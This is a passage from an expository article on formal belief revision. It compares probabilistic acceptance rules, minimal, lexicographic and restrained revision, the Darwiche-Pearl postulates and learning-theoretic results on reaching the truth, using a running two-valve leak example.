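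The odds rule does allow the agent to condition a plausibility order. Under this rule, one world is more plausible than another if it is more than twice as probable, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds that no other world exceeds in plausibility. At the start, *a* is more plausible than *c*, and no other pair is ranked. Conditioning preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining worlds, so it also preserves their order. The agent could therefore keep only the order, delete worlds as evidence rules them out, and always have the same beliefs as if it had conditioned its probabilities.

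But the order is not a total preorder, because *a* ranks above *c* while *b* is ranked neither above nor below either of them, as in Booth and Varzinczak's example with ranges of plausibility. With three worlds, there are nineteen possible orders of Lin and Kelly's kind, and thirteen correspond to total preorders. In each of the other six, two worlds are ranked against each other and the third is unranked against both.

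### Why AGM revision cannot track conditioning

Lin and Kelly prove that the trouble is not peculiar to these rules. If there are at least three worlds (or, in their terms, three complete answers to a question), no acceptance rule can track conditioning and satisfy both inclusion and preservation, provided that it meets four conditions:

- *Consistency*: the agent never believes a contradiction.
- *Non-scepticism*: for each world, there is some probability distribution at which the agent believes that this world is the true one, and it still does at all distributions close enough to that one.
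- *Non-opinionation*: there is likewise some region of distributions where the agent's strongest belief leaves two or more worlds open.
- *Corner-monotonicity*: if the agent believes that a world is the true one, it still does when its probabilities move straight towards certainty of that world.

The conflict arises in the valve example. Suppose that when only two worlds are left, the agent believes the likelier one only if it is more than twice as probable as the other. After *p* it believes *a* (odds of 2.5 to 1), and after *q* it is undecided between *b* and *c* (1.5 to 1). By inclusion, its conclusion after *p* must follow from its earlier beliefs and *p*, so those beliefs already excluded *c*. If they had left *b* open, they would have been compatible with *q*, and by preservation the agent would still exclude *c* after *q*. It doesn't, so its earlier beliefs also excluded *b*, which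 means it believed from the start that only A leaks. By preservation, it must still believe this after learning that not both valves leak. But *a* is only 1.67 times as probable as *b*, so the assumed rule doesn't allow that belief.

Any other cut-off leads to the same contradiction for suitable probabilities. The agent could keep both postulates and avoid the contradiction only by choosing between *a* and *b* at all odds except one exact ratio, which non-opinionation forbids.

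Lin and Kelly therefore give up preservation. Leitgeb's original rule violates inclusion, while his later theory satisfies both postulates but gives up strict tracking. Defenders of a fixed threshold give up preservation and closure, and with closure the guarantee of consistency. An AGM theorist can also reject non-scepticism and treat belief as certainty, since a threshold of 1 satisfies all the basic postulates. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) studies threshold beliefs that are closed, and revises them with as little change as possible by a method closely related to Jeffrey's rule.

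### How finely to divide the possibilities

The stability and odds rules both compare single worlds, so their results depend on what counts as one world. Suppose the agent distinguishes two ways for valve B to leak on its own, at the seal or at the stem, and gives each a probability of 0.15. Nothing else changes, so "exactly one valve leaks" still has a probability of 0.8. The only stable set is now the whole list of worlds, so under Leitgeb's rule the agent believes nothing beyond what it knows. Under the odds rule, it rejects *c* and both versions of *b* and believes that only A leaks, even though this is no more probable than its negation. A fixed threshold gives the same result as before.

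Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, use this sensitivity against both theories. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. Each possible number of flips is as probable as all the larger numbers together, so only the full set of possible numbers is stable, and the agent can't even believe that heads will come up within a hundred flips. They point out that biasing the coin doesn't help much, since stability then allows only one substantial belief, that the first flip will land heads. Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, similarly argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life.

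Their objection to the odds rule uses a deck of cards that is fair with probability 0.9 and otherwise consists of 52 aces of spades. An agent about to draw a card might treat each of the 52 possible draws from a fair deck as a separate possibility, with a probability of about 0.017. With a cut-off of 0.2, the agent rejects all 52 and believes that the deck is a trick deck, which has a probability of 0.1. If the fair deck had more cards, the agent could believe a proposition with an arbitrarily low probability.

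Goodman and Salow's alternative makes belief relative to a question. The agent collects possible answers from the most probable down, adding tied answers at the same time, until their total probability reaches a threshold. It then believes that the true answer is among the collected answers. Its beliefs are closed and never improbable, and in a fair lottery it has no view about which ticket will win, because all the tickets tie. For the valves, a threshold of 0.75 gives the beliefs in the first row of the table.

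This rule can violate both preservation and inclusion, and in the coin example both violations seem reasonable. With a threshold of 0.99, the agent believes that heads will come up within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, it expects heads within the *next* seven and no longer believes that seven flips in all will be enough, which violates preservation. If it instead hears from someone who saw the whole experiment that seven flips were enough, it concludes that six were enough, because what it had merely believed is now part of its evidence. This violates inclusion. In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow likewise argue that the logic of rational belief revision is much weaker than philosophers usually suppose.

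The choice of question still matters. Before a hundred flips of a fair coin, an agent that asks how many heads there will be can believe that there will be no more than 90. If it asks for the exact sequence, every answer is equally probable, so it has no such belief. But coarse questions allow sharper reversals of belief. Suppose the agent with the deck of cards asks only whether the deck is fair, and has a threshold of 0.85. It believes that the deck is fair and then draws the ace of spades. A fair deck could have produced that card, but the draw raises the probability of a trick deck to just above 0.85, so the agent now believes that the deck is not fair.

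## Minimal and lexicographic revision

An agent that conditions a plausibility order deletes the worlds its evidence contradicts, so it can't restore them if the evidence turns out to be false. Two other rules keep all the worlds and reorder them. When the agent learns $E$, *minimal revision* moves only the most plausible worlds in $E$ to the top of the order. *Lexicographic revision* moves every world in $E$ above every world outside it.

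### How each rule rearranges the order

Write $\preceq$ for the old order and $\preceq'$ for the new one. Under minimal revision,

$$w \preceq' v \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w \in \min(E), \text{ or } v \notin \min(E) \text{ and } w \preceq v.$$

The worlds in $\min(E)$ come first, and all the others keep their old order. Under lexicographic revision,

$$w \preceq' v \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w \in E \text{ and } v \notin E, \text{ or } w \preceq v \text{ and } E \text{ contains both or neither}.$$

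Lexicographic revision puts the worlds in $E$ first and keeps the old order within $E$ and within its complement. After a single observation, minimal revision, lexicographic revision and conditioning all make the worlds in $\min(E)$ the most plausible, so they lead to the same beliefs. The rest of the order differs, which matters as soon as the agent learns something else.

Suppose the agent starts with the order *a* (only A leaks), *b* (only B leaks), *c* (both leak). It sees A drip (*p*), then B (*q*), then A again. The table lists the worlds from most to least plausible:

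| Evidence so far | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| *p* | *a*, *c* | *a*, *c*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| *p*, *q* | *c* | *c*, *b*, *a* | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| *p*, *q*, *p* | *c* | *c*, *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |

With conditioning or lexicographic revision, the agent concludes after the second drip that both valves leak. With minimal revision, it first believes that only A leaks, then only B, then only A again. Its final plausibility order is the same as its initial one, even though it has seen both valves drip.

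The rules start to differ at the first drip. The agent already believed that A leaks, so none of the rules changes its beliefs. But lexicographic revision moves *c* above *b*, because A leaks in *c* and not in *b*, while minimal revision leaves *c* at the bottom. Under lexicographic revision, *c* is therefore the most plausible world in which B leaks when B drips as well.

Minimal revision also requires $E$ to have a most plausible world. The pipeline inspector, who always considers more leaks more plausible, might learn that the number of leaks is even. No even number is most plausible, so minimal revision leaves the ordering unchanged and the inspector doesn't come to believe the report. Lexicographic revision ranks every even number as more plausible than every odd one, so the inspector believes the report.

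### Why anyone proposed them

Most authors credit minimal revision to the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, who calls it natural revision in *Sequences of Revisions* (1992). AGM theory requires an agent to give up as few beliefs as possible, but it places almost no constraints on how the agent's conditional beliefs change. Boutilier extends the principle to them by keeping as much of the old plausibility order as the AGM postulates allow, and proves that the agent then keeps as many conditional beliefs as it can. For example, suppose an agent believes, conditional on a leak at valve A, that valve B is sound. If the agent then sees B drip, minimal revision preserves this conditional belief, whereas lexicographic revision replaces it with the belief that, conditional on a leak at A, both valves leak.

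Minimal revision is also easy to compute. Boutilier shows that any sequence of minimal revisions leads to the same beliefs as a single revision of the original order by a suitable proposition. For the three drips, that proposition is *p*. *Revision Sequences and Nested Conditionals* (1993) and *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs* (1995) use this to evaluate nested conditionals, such as "if B leaked, then if A leaked too, the floor would be flooded", without revising the order step by step.

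Boutilier motivates minimal revision with a search for a fault. One test suggests that component A is faulty, and the next suggests that the fault is in B instead. The agent can't revise by the conjunction of the two results, because they conflict. But Boutilier thinks that in many circumstances the agent shouldn't discard the first result, since it may affect how the agent takes in the second. This view is in tension with the rule, because after the first test the agent believes that B is not faulty. The second result therefore contradicts its beliefs, and in such cases minimal revision leads to the beliefs the agent would have had from the second result alone.

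*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2006) traces lexicographic revision to work by Abhaya Nayak in 1993. All AGM rules give the latest evidence priority over older beliefs. Nayak's rule extends this to the whole history, so more recent evidence always outranks less recent evidence. An agent that has learned $E$ still believes it after learning $F$, unless $F$ contradicts $E$ outright. The agent can give up $E$ in that case because the worlds outside $E$ remain in the order, ranked below all the worlds in $E$.

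(The names can mislead. Dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how information changes what agents know and believe, calls lexicographic revision "radical upgrade". Hans Rott uses "radical revision" for a rule that makes the evidence irrevocable, which is closer to conditioning.)

Spohn had already described both rules in 1988 and rejected them, because he found that lexicographic revision treats evidence as almost beyond doubt and minimal revision treats it as barely reliable. He also objected that the agent can't always undo a change. Neither rule ever makes two worlds tie if one was more plausible than the other, so once an observation has broken a tie, no later observation restores it. His third objection was that the order of the evidence matters even when the pieces of evidence are compatible. In the valve example, this is much more serious for minimal revision, which leads to *b* after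 *p* then *q* but to *a* after *q* then *p*. Lexicographic revision leads to *c* either way, and only the ranking of *a* and *b* below it depends on which valve dripped first.

### Lexicographic revision and conditioning on true observations

Lexicographic revision is named after the order of words in a dictionary, which depends on the first letter where two words differ. It similarly compares two worlds by the latest observation that is true in only one of them, and ranks that world higher. If there is no such observation, the two worlds keep their original order.

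We can use this description to prove that lexicographic revision and conditioning always have the same most plausible worlds when the observations are true. Let $D$ be the set of worlds in which all the observations so far are true. If the observations are in fact true, $D$ contains at least the true world.

1. Take a world *w* in $D$ and a world *v* outside it. The latest observation on which they differ is the last one that is false in *v*. It is true in *w*, so *w* ranks above *v*.
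2. Take two worlds in $D$. They don't differ on any observation, so they keep their original order.
3. The lexicographic order therefore starts with the worlds in $D$, in their original order. These are exactly the worlds that conditioning leaves, in the order in which it leaves them.

So each entry under "Conditioning" in the table above is the beginning of the entry next to it. The proof also covers infinite orders with no most plausible world, because belief there depends only on what is true from some point in the order upwards.

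The proof uses the truth of the observations only to show that $D$ is not empty. The two rules therefore agree on any observations that could all be true together, even if some are false. But when the observations contradict one another, conditioning leaves no worlds, while an agent that revises lexicographically believes the latest observation and can later recover from the error.

Baltag and colleagues compare the three rules on whether the agent keeps believing everything it has observed, and on what happens when it observes something it already believed:

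| Rule | Agent still believes all past observations | Beliefs unchanged by evidence already believed | Whole order unchanged by evidence already believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | yes | yes | no |
| Lexicographic revision | yes, if they can all be true together | yes | no |
| Minimal revision | no, even if they are all true | yes | yes |

The valve agent loses its first observation because minimal revision leaves the whole order unchanged. The agent already believed that A leaks, but only because of its starting order. Seeing A drip should have given this belief better support, and minimal revision has no way to record that change. Baltag and colleagues show that this also reduces the rule's power to learn.

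### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

The AGM postulates determine which worlds come first after a revision but leave the rest of the order open, so they permit some strange rules. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, discuss a rule that satisfies every AGM postulate and that others have called amnesic revision. Under this rule, an agent that learns something contrary to its beliefs forgets all of them and believes only the new evidence.

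Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that the AGM postulates are too weak to protect an agent's conditional beliefs, and add four more. Each has a version about beliefs and an equivalent version about the order. In the table, the agent learns $E$ and then $F$, *w* and *v* are any two worlds, and the order is the one after $E$:

| Postulate | Condition on the order | Condition on beliefs |
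|---|---|---|
| C1 | If *w* and *v* are both in $E$, their order stays the same. | If $F$ implies $E$, the agent ends with the beliefs it would have had from $F$ alone. |
| C2 | If *w* and *v* are both outside $E$, their order stays the same. | If $F$ contradicts $E$, the agent ends with the beliefs it would have had from $F$ alone. |
| C3 | If *w* is in $E$, *v* is not, and *w* was more plausible than *v*, it still is. | If $F$ alone would have made the agent believe $E$, it believes $E$ at the end. |
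| C4 | If *w* is in $E$, *v* is not, and *w* was at least as plausible as *v*, it still is. | If $F$ alone would not have made the agent reject $E$, it doesn't reject $E$ at the end. |

Lexicographic revision meets C1 and C2 because it keeps the old order within $E$ and outside $E$. It meets C3 and C4 because it puts every world in $E$ above every world outside it.

Minimal revision satisfies C1 through C4. It moves only the most plausible worlds in $E$ to the top. These already ranked above the rest of $E$, so the order within $E$ doesn't change, as C1 requires. It moves no worlds outside $E$, which gives C2. For C3 and C4, let *w* be in $E$ and *v* outside it. Either *w* moves and ends up above *v*, or the order of the two stays the same.

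Conditioning can't satisfy C2. When $F$ contradicts $E$, C2 requires an agent who learns $E$ and then $F$ to have the beliefs that $F$ alone would have produced, but conditioning on $E$ eliminates every world in $F$.

The four postulates don't fully determine the new order. When the agent with the order *a*, *b*, *c* sees B drip, *b* must come first, since it is the most plausible world in which B leaks, but the agent may rank *a* above *c*, rank *c* above *a*, or let them tie. If A drips next, the agent will believe in the first case that only A leaks, in the second that both leak, and in the third that A leaks, with no view about B. Minimal revision ranks *a* above *c*, and lexicographic revision ranks *c* above *a*. In general, as Booth and Meyer point out, minimal revision changes the order least among all the rules that meet the postulates, and lexicographic revision changes it most.

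Numerical ranks can settle the question case by case. Jin and Thielscher propose a variant of Spohn's rule that shifts the worlds in $E$ down until the best of them has rank 0, and adds a fixed number $m$ to the rank of every world outside $E$. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* start with ranks 0, 1 and 2, and B drips. With $m = 1$, *a* and *c* tie at rank 1. With $m = 2$, *a* goes to rank 2 and *c* to rank 1, as in lexicographic revision. If *c* starts at rank 4 instead, $m = 1$ gives the order *b*, *a*, *c*, as in minimal revision. Unlike Spohn's rule, which sets the firmness of the new belief, this rule adds to the firmness the belief already had. Each repeated report therefore makes the belief firmer, which suits an agent that hears from several independent sources.

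C2 is the disputed one of the four. Jin and Thielscher discuss a counterexample from Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez about an electric circuit with an adder and a multiplier. The agent starts with no information, learns that both parts work, and then learns that the adder doesn't. The new report contradicts the old one, so C2 requires the agent to believe only what it would have believed from the new report alone. The agent must therefore stop believing that the multiplier works, even though it has no evidence that the multiplier is broken.

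Jin and Thielscher defend C2 because learning $E$ gives no reason to reorder the worlds in which $E$ is false, just as it gives no reason to reorder those in which it is true. They also argue that the rules favoured by the two critics don't revise by a single proposition, since they attach a whole ranking of worlds to each piece of evidence. With lexicographic revision, the agent can also avoid the counterexample by entering "the adder works" and "the multiplier works" as two separate observations. It then still believes in the multiplier after hearing that the adder is broken, and C2 holds throughout. In that case, the counterexample is an objection to treating two independent facts as one observation. With minimal revision, the agent loses its belief in the multiplier even if it enters the two facts separately.

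### The red bird

Darwiche and Pearl also gave the best-known argument against minimal revision. An agent sees a strange animal that looks like a bird and believes it is one. The animal comes closer and is clearly red, so the agent believes it is a red bird. Then an expert examines the animal and finds that it isn't a bird. The agent should still believe that the animal is red, because its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird.

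Under minimal revision, the agent loses the belief that the animal is red. The agent initially considers four possible worlds. The two in which the animal is a bird, red or not, are equally plausible. The two in which it is not a bird are less plausible and also tie. When the agent learns that the animal is red, minimal revision moves only the red-bird world to the top and leaves the two non-bird worlds tied. When the expert then rules out a bird, those two worlds become the most plausible, so the agent has no view about the colour. Lexicographic revision ranks both red worlds above both non-red worlds, so after the expert's verdict the agent believes that the animal is red and not a bird.

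The same thing happens whenever new evidence contradicts what the agent believes. Under minimal revision, if the agent rejects $F$ after learning $E$ and then learns $F$, it ends up with the beliefs it would have had if it had never learned $E$. An agent that has just seen valve B drip believes that A is sound, so if it then sees A drip, it loses what it learned from B's drip. Booth and Meyer quote Rott's complaint that the rule accepts the last piece of evidence without reservation but treats the one before it "with utter disrespect".

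The Darwiche-Pearl postulates don't rule this out, since minimal revision satisfies them. Jin and Thielscher explain why. When the agent sees that the animal is red, it ought to acquire a new conditional belief, that the animal is red even if it isn't a bird. The four postulates protect conditional beliefs that the agent already has and keep it from gaining some bad ones, but never require it to gain one. Jin and Thielscher therefore propose a further postulate, which they call independence and which Booth and Meyer found separately:

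$$\text{if } w \in E,\; v \notin E \text{ and } w \preceq v, \quad\text{then } w \prec' v,$$

where $\prec'$ means "strictly more plausible than" in the new order. In other words, whenever a world in $E$ ties with a world outside it, the evidence must break the tie. This implies both C3 and C4. It excludes minimal revision, which left the two worlds without a bird tied, and permits lexicographic revision.

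### Restrained revision

Booth and Meyer argue that lexicographic revision also has a counterexample. Visitors to a wildlife park see a creature that is clearly red but too far away to tell whether it is a bird. A local tells them that since it is red, it is a bird, and they believe this. When the creature comes closer, they see that it isn't a bird. Booth and Meyer say that the visitors should trust their first observation and still believe that the creature is red.

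Lexicographic revision leads them to believe the opposite. It treats the local's remark as "if red, then a bird", which is false only if the creature is red and not a bird. That world falls to the bottom of the order, below the worlds where the creature isn't red. When the visitors see that it isn't a bird, they conclude that it isn't red either. The result depends on the order of the evidence. If the local had spoken before the visitors saw the colour, they would have gone on believing that the creature is red, because the sighting would have been more recent than the remark.

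So Booth and Meyer propose *restrained revision* as a middle course. Like minimal revision, it moves the most plausible worlds in $E$ to the top. The other worlds keep their old order, except that a world in $E$ now ranks above any world outside $E$ that it was tied with. Among the rules that satisfy C1, C2 and the independence postulate, restrained revision changes the order least. It gives the answers Booth and Meyer want in both examples. With the red bird, it breaks the tie between the two worlds without a bird in favour of the red one. At the wildlife park, it leaves the world with a red creature that isn't a bird above the worlds where the creature isn't red.

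An agent can carry out restrained revision in two steps. It first uses the evidence only to break ties in its old order, and then applies minimal revision. Odile Papini had studied the first step as a kind of backwards revision, in which the old order takes priority over the evidence.

The three rules for reordering, and conditioning, all follow one pattern when an agent learns $E$ and then $F$. Either the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had from learning "$E$ and $F$" in one go, or the rule ignores $E$ and the agent has the beliefs it would have had from $F$ alone. The rules differ in when they ignore $E$:

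| Rule | When the agent's final beliefs ignore $E$ |
|---|---|
| Minimal revision | after learning $E$ alone, the agent would reject $F$ |
| Restrained revision | after learning either one alone, the agent would reject the other |
| Lexicographic revision | $E$ and $F$ can't both be true |
| Conditioning | never, but no worlds remain if $E$ and $F$ can't both be true |

For the valves, restrained revision is no better than minimal revision. An agent that learns only *p* believes B is sound, and one that learns only *q* believes A is sound, so the rule treats the two drips as if they contradicted each other. The two rules are identical on an order without ties, and with *a*, *b*, *c* at the start they give the same results for all three drips.

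Darwiche and Pearl had used a case with this structure to argue against the principle behind restrained revision. An agent believes at first that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. Persuasive evidence then points to John, and later to Mary. Darwiche and Pearl think the agent should conclude that both were involved, but restrained revision makes it conclude that only Mary did it. Booth and Meyer reply that this argument assumes newer information should take precedence over older, which the wildlife park example shows is sometimes wrong.

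The reply is reasonable if the agent had good grounds for thinking there was only one murderer. It doesn't help with the valves, where the belief in a single leak was only a starting assumption. Booth and Meyer prove that, under restrained revision, an agent never gives up its initial beliefs if each later observation, taken singly, is compatible with them. They count this as an advantage. But suppose the valve agent starts with *a* and *b* tied as most plausible, so it believes that exactly one valve leaks. A drip from either valve is compatible with this belief, but drips from both refute it. Under restrained revision, the agent will keep believing in a single leak however many drips it sees from each valve.

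The two counterexamples also differ in whether the evidence is consistent. At the wildlife park, the visitors learn that the creature is red, that it is a bird if it is red, and that it isn't a bird. These reports can't all be true, so one must be wrong. Lexicographic revision gives up the oldest, which is a crude policy when the reports differ in reliability. Jin and Thielscher similarly say that the method is arguably suitable only for an agent with full confidence in its new evidence. In the red bird example, "red" and "not a bird" are compatible, but minimal revision still loses one of them. If an agent's observations are all true, the wildlife park is therefore no objection to lexicographic revision, but the red bird is still an objection to minimal revision.

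### Evidence that holds only in current conditions

In *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, Liberatore (2023) defends minimal revision by asking when it is the right rule to use. In his example, Bruno's cat has escaped at a railway station, and Bruno believes it is outside. In the street, he hears meowing from under a pickup. Then a station employee phones to say that the cat is in one of the station rooms. Bruno should now believe that his cat isn't outside but still believe that he heard meowing. Minimal revision makes him lose his belief about the meowing, just as it made the agent lose its belief that the animal was red.

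In a second version of the story, Bruno hears nothing, but he sees something moving like a cat under the pickup. Since he thinks his cat is out there, he believes he saw a cat. After the phone call, he has much less reason to think so, because it could have been some other animal. Minimal revision correctly drops the belief here, while lexicographic revision keeps it.

Both stories have the form "*x*, then *y*, then not *x*", where *x* is that the cat is outside. Bruno should still believe *y* at the end of the first story, but not at the end of the second. No rule that takes only these three propositions as input can give the right answer in both, so Liberatore concludes that the stories need different inputs. In the first, Bruno heard meowing regardless of where his cat was, while in the second he learned only that *if* his cat was outside, there was a cat under the pickup. Minimal revision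 treats all evidence like that in the second story, as holding only in the current conditions.

Liberatore makes this exact with a rule for learning a conditional "if $P$, then $E$". The rule puts every world in $P$ where $E$ is true above every world in $P$ where $E$ is false, and it doesn't move the worlds outside $P$. Minimal revision by $E$ gives the same order as this rule when $P$ contains exactly the worlds at least as plausible as the best world in $E$. If the agent's beliefs contradict the evidence, the current conditions therefore extend beyond what it believes, down the order to the first world where the evidence is true.

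For the agent with the order *a*, *b*, *c*, the best world where B leaks is *b*, so the current conditions are {*a*, *b*}. Minimal revision therefore treats a drip at B as the information that *if exactly one valve leaks*, it is B. This would be a sensible way to take advice from a plumber who has heard about the puddle over the phone and says, "If it's just the one valve, it'll be B." The plumber has said nothing about the case where both leak, so *c* should stay where it is, and if the agent later learns that A leaks, it has no reason to think that B leaks too. But minimal revision is the wrong rule for an actual drip at B, which proves that B leaks whatever the state of A.

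A defender of lexicographic revision could still dispute the second story about the cat. Bruno saw something moving like a cat and inferred that it was one. Suppose he treats only the movement as his observation. His order can rank a cat as the most likely cause if his own cat is outside, and rank a cat and some other animal equally if it isn't. Lexicographic revision then gives the right answer in both stories. After the phone call, Bruno still believes that something moved under the pickup, but he no longer has a view about whether it was a cat.

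## Which rules reach the truth from true observations

The red bird, wildlife park and Bruno's cat examples test revision rules against people's judgments about what an agent ought to believe, and people disagree about some of these cases. Learning theorists instead test whether a rule leads an agent who receives only true observations to the true world, whichever world that is.

### Settling on the true world

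A *learning method* is any function from finite sequences of observations to sets of worlds. The set it gives for a sequence is its conjecture. The function need not be sensible, or even computable. A revision rule with a starting plausibility order is a learning method. Its conjecture is the set of worlds that are most plausible after the revisions.

Baltag and colleagues take their standard of success from Gold. A method $L$ *identifies* a world $w$ *in the limit* if, on every sound and complete stream $O_1, O_2, \dots$ for $w$, there is a stage $n$ such that

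$$L(O_1, \dots, O_k) = \{w\} \quad \text{for every } k \ge n.$$

A method identifies a problem (a set of worlds with a set of observations) if it identifies every world in that set. A problem is *learnable* if some method identifies it.

The valve problem is learnable. The agent can guess *a* (only A leaks) while it has seen only A drip, *b* (only B leaks) while it has seen only B drip, and *c* (both leak) once it has seen both. In *a* and *b* the guess is right from the first drip, and in *c* it becomes right when the second valve drips, however late that is. The definition requires the stage $n$ to exist, but it doesn't require the agent to know when it has reached that stage. In world *a* the agent can never know, since B might still drip later.

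Some problems are not learnable. Suppose an endless row of valves is numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent knows that at least one leaks, and that either finitely many leak or all of them do. As before, it sees only drips. No method identifies every world in this problem. The proof uses a result published by Lenore and Manuel Blum in 1975: if a method identifies a world, some finite sequence of observations true in that world *locks* the method onto it. After that sequence, the method conjectures that world, and no further observations true in the world change its conjecture. If there were no such sequence, one could build a stream that lists the true observations one by one and, after each, adds further true observations that make the method change its conjecture. The stream would be sound and complete, but the method would never settle on the world.

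A sequence that locks a method on the conjecture that all the valves leak contains drips from only finitely many valves. If those are the only leaky ones, the agent may see this sequence and then only more drips from the same valves, forever, and it will keep concluding that every valve leaks. Gold's original example has the same structure, but with languages instead of valves.

A revision rule is *universal* if, for every learnable problem, there is some starting order from which the rule solves it. This is a demanding standard, because the rule has to match methods that can reread all their past data. But the starting order can differ for each problem, so a universal rule can still fail if an agent starts from the wrong one.

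### Finite tell-tales

Dana Angluin found in 1980 what separates the learnable problems from the others. Write $O_s$ for the set of observations that are true in world *s*. A *finite tell-tale* for *s* is a finite set $D_s$ of observations from $O_s$ such that, for any world *t*,

$$D_s \subseteq O_t \subseteq O_s \quad \text{only if} \quad t = s.$$

The tell-tale protects the agent from overshooting, which means settling on *s* when the truth is some other world *t* and everything observable in *t* is also true in *s*. The agent would then never observe anything that contradicts its mistake. This can't happen once the tell-tale for *s* has appeared, because in any other world that fits the tell-tale, some observation is true that is false in *s*. If that world is the true one, the agent will eventually make that observation.

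For the valves, the tell-tale for *c* has to contain both *p* ("A leaks") and *q* ("B leaks"). *p* alone is not enough, because it also fits *a*, and everything observable in *a* is also true in *c*. The empty set is enough for *a*, because no other world's observations are all true in *a*. The same goes for *b*. In the endless row, "all the valves leak" has no finite tell-tale, because any finite set of drips also fits a world where only those valves leak.

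A problem is learnable if and only if every world in it has a finite tell-tale. If the problem is learnable, the observations in a locking sequence for *s* form a tell-tale for *s*. If some other world *t* fitted these observations and $O_t \subseteq O_s$, a stream for *t* could begin with the locking sequence, and the method would stay with *s* forever.

In the other direction, an agent can use the tell-tales to find the true world. It numbers the worlds and always guesses the first one whose tell-tale has appeared in full and which no observation has contradicted. The true world *s* eventually meets both conditions and continues to meet them. An earlier world may also meet them for a while, but if everything in its tell-tale is true in *s*, then some observation is true in *s* and false in that world, and that observation eventually arrives. Only finitely many worlds come before *s*, so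 the agent eventually guesses *s* and never changes its guess.

### A starting order that makes conditioning universal

An agent that uses this method has to store a catalogue of tell-tales and everything it has observed, while an agent that conditions stores only a list of surviving worlds and their order. Baltag and colleagues prove that this list is enough if the order is right. They rank *s* above *t* whenever *t* fits the tell-tale for *s*. If *s* is the true world, the agent eventually observes its tell-tale and has by then deleted every world that doesn't fit it, so *s* ranks above all the others that remain. The agent never deletes *s*, because its observations are true, so from then on it believes that *s* is the true world.

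The difficulty is that tell-tales can make conflicting demands. If *a* and *b* both have the empty set as their tell-tale, each fits the other's, so each would have to rank above the other. The remedy is to number the worlds and enlarge their tell-tales in turn:

1. For each world *s*, look at the worlds with lower numbers that fit its tell-tale.
2. If some observation is true in *s* but false in one of these worlds, add one such observation to the tell-tale for *s*, so that the other world no longer fits.
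3. Rank *s* above every other world that fits its enlarged tell-tale.

Each tell-tale remains finite because only finitely many worlds have lower numbers. If *a*, *b* and *c* have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, then the tell-tale of *a* stays empty, *q* is added to that of *b* because it is false in *a*, and that of *c* already contains *p* and *q*. So *a* ranks highest, then *b*, then *c*.

The enlarged tell-tales can't put worlds in a circle. Suppose they did, and take the shortest such circle, in which each world fits the tell-tale of the one before it. If everything observable in one of the worlds is also true in the next, the next world fits the tell-tale of the one before both, and dropping the world in between gives a shorter circle. (When there are only two worlds in the circle, the definition of a tell-tale rules this case out directly.) Otherwise step 2 guarantees that each world in the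 circle has a higher number than the one before, which is impossible all the way round. The remaining pairs can then go in any order that keeps the ranking transitive. (The published definition of the order has the two worlds the wrong way round, but the proof needs it as given here.)

Conditioning is therefore universal. Lexicographic revision is too, because on true observations it puts the worlds that conditioning keeps at the top, in the same order. Only the top of the lexicographic order has to stop changing. If both valves leak and drip in turn, *c* stays first from the second drip on, while *a* and *b* keep changing places below it.

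### Why both leaks must come last

The valve example is small enough that we can check every starting order. In world *a* the agent observes only *p*, so conditioning leaves both *a* and *c* possible for ever. If *c* ranks above *a*, the agent believes for ever that both valves leak. If the two tie, it never forms a view about B. World *a* must therefore rank strictly above *c*, and *b* must too, by the same argument. The order of *a* and *b* doesn't matter, so three of the thirteen possible orders work.

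To be sure of reaching the truth, an agent must start by believing that there is a single leak, even if it has reason to think that leaks usually come in pairs. If it wrongly believes in one leak, the other valve will drip and the agent will revise its belief, but no observation will reveal the error if it wrongly believes in two. Gierasimczuk and Skafte, in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge* (2026), compare such orders to Occam's razor, because they favour worlds that fit the data tightly.

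Baccini and colleagues show that an order suits conditioning on a given problem if and only if every world *s* has a finite set of true observations such that every other world that fits them ranks strictly below *s*. The same orders suit lexicographic revision. Baccini and colleagues also extend the result to orders that leave some pairs of worlds unranked, with an additional condition for those pairs.

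### Minimal revision and inductive amnesia

An agent that uses minimal revision also has to rank *a* and *b* above *c*, for the same reason. Each drip then puts *a* or *b* at the top and leaves *c* at the bottom, as in the earlier example, so the agent can never reach *c*. If B drips once and then only A drips, the agent settles permanently on the false belief that only A leaks.

The next table lists, for five starting orders, the worlds that an agent is bound to reach if they are the true ones:

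| Starting order | Conditioning or lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b* and *c* | *a* and *b* |
| *a* and *b* tied, then *c* | *a*, *b* and *c* | *a* and *b* |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | *a* and *c* | *a* and *c* |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *c* | *c* |
| all three tied | *c* | *c* |

Minimal revision's main weakness is that no order suits it. In the last three rows, where the order suits none of the rules, it does as well as the other two, but it does worse with some other unsuitable orders. For example, if *b* comes first and *a* and *c* tie below it, the other two rules are guaranteed to reach *c*, but minimal revision is not.

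Kevin Kelly described this kind of failure in the late 1990s and named it *inductive amnesia*. Under some rules that change beliefs as little as possible, an agent can't both predict the future and remember the past. In the first row of the table, an agent that uses minimal revision correctly predicts in world *a* that B will never drip, but in world *c* it forgets one valve's drip as soon as it sees the other's. In the fourth row, it remembers both drips in *c*, but in *a* it waits forever for B to drip. Baltag and colleagues say this happens because minimal revision leaves the whole order unchanged when the agent already believes the evidence.

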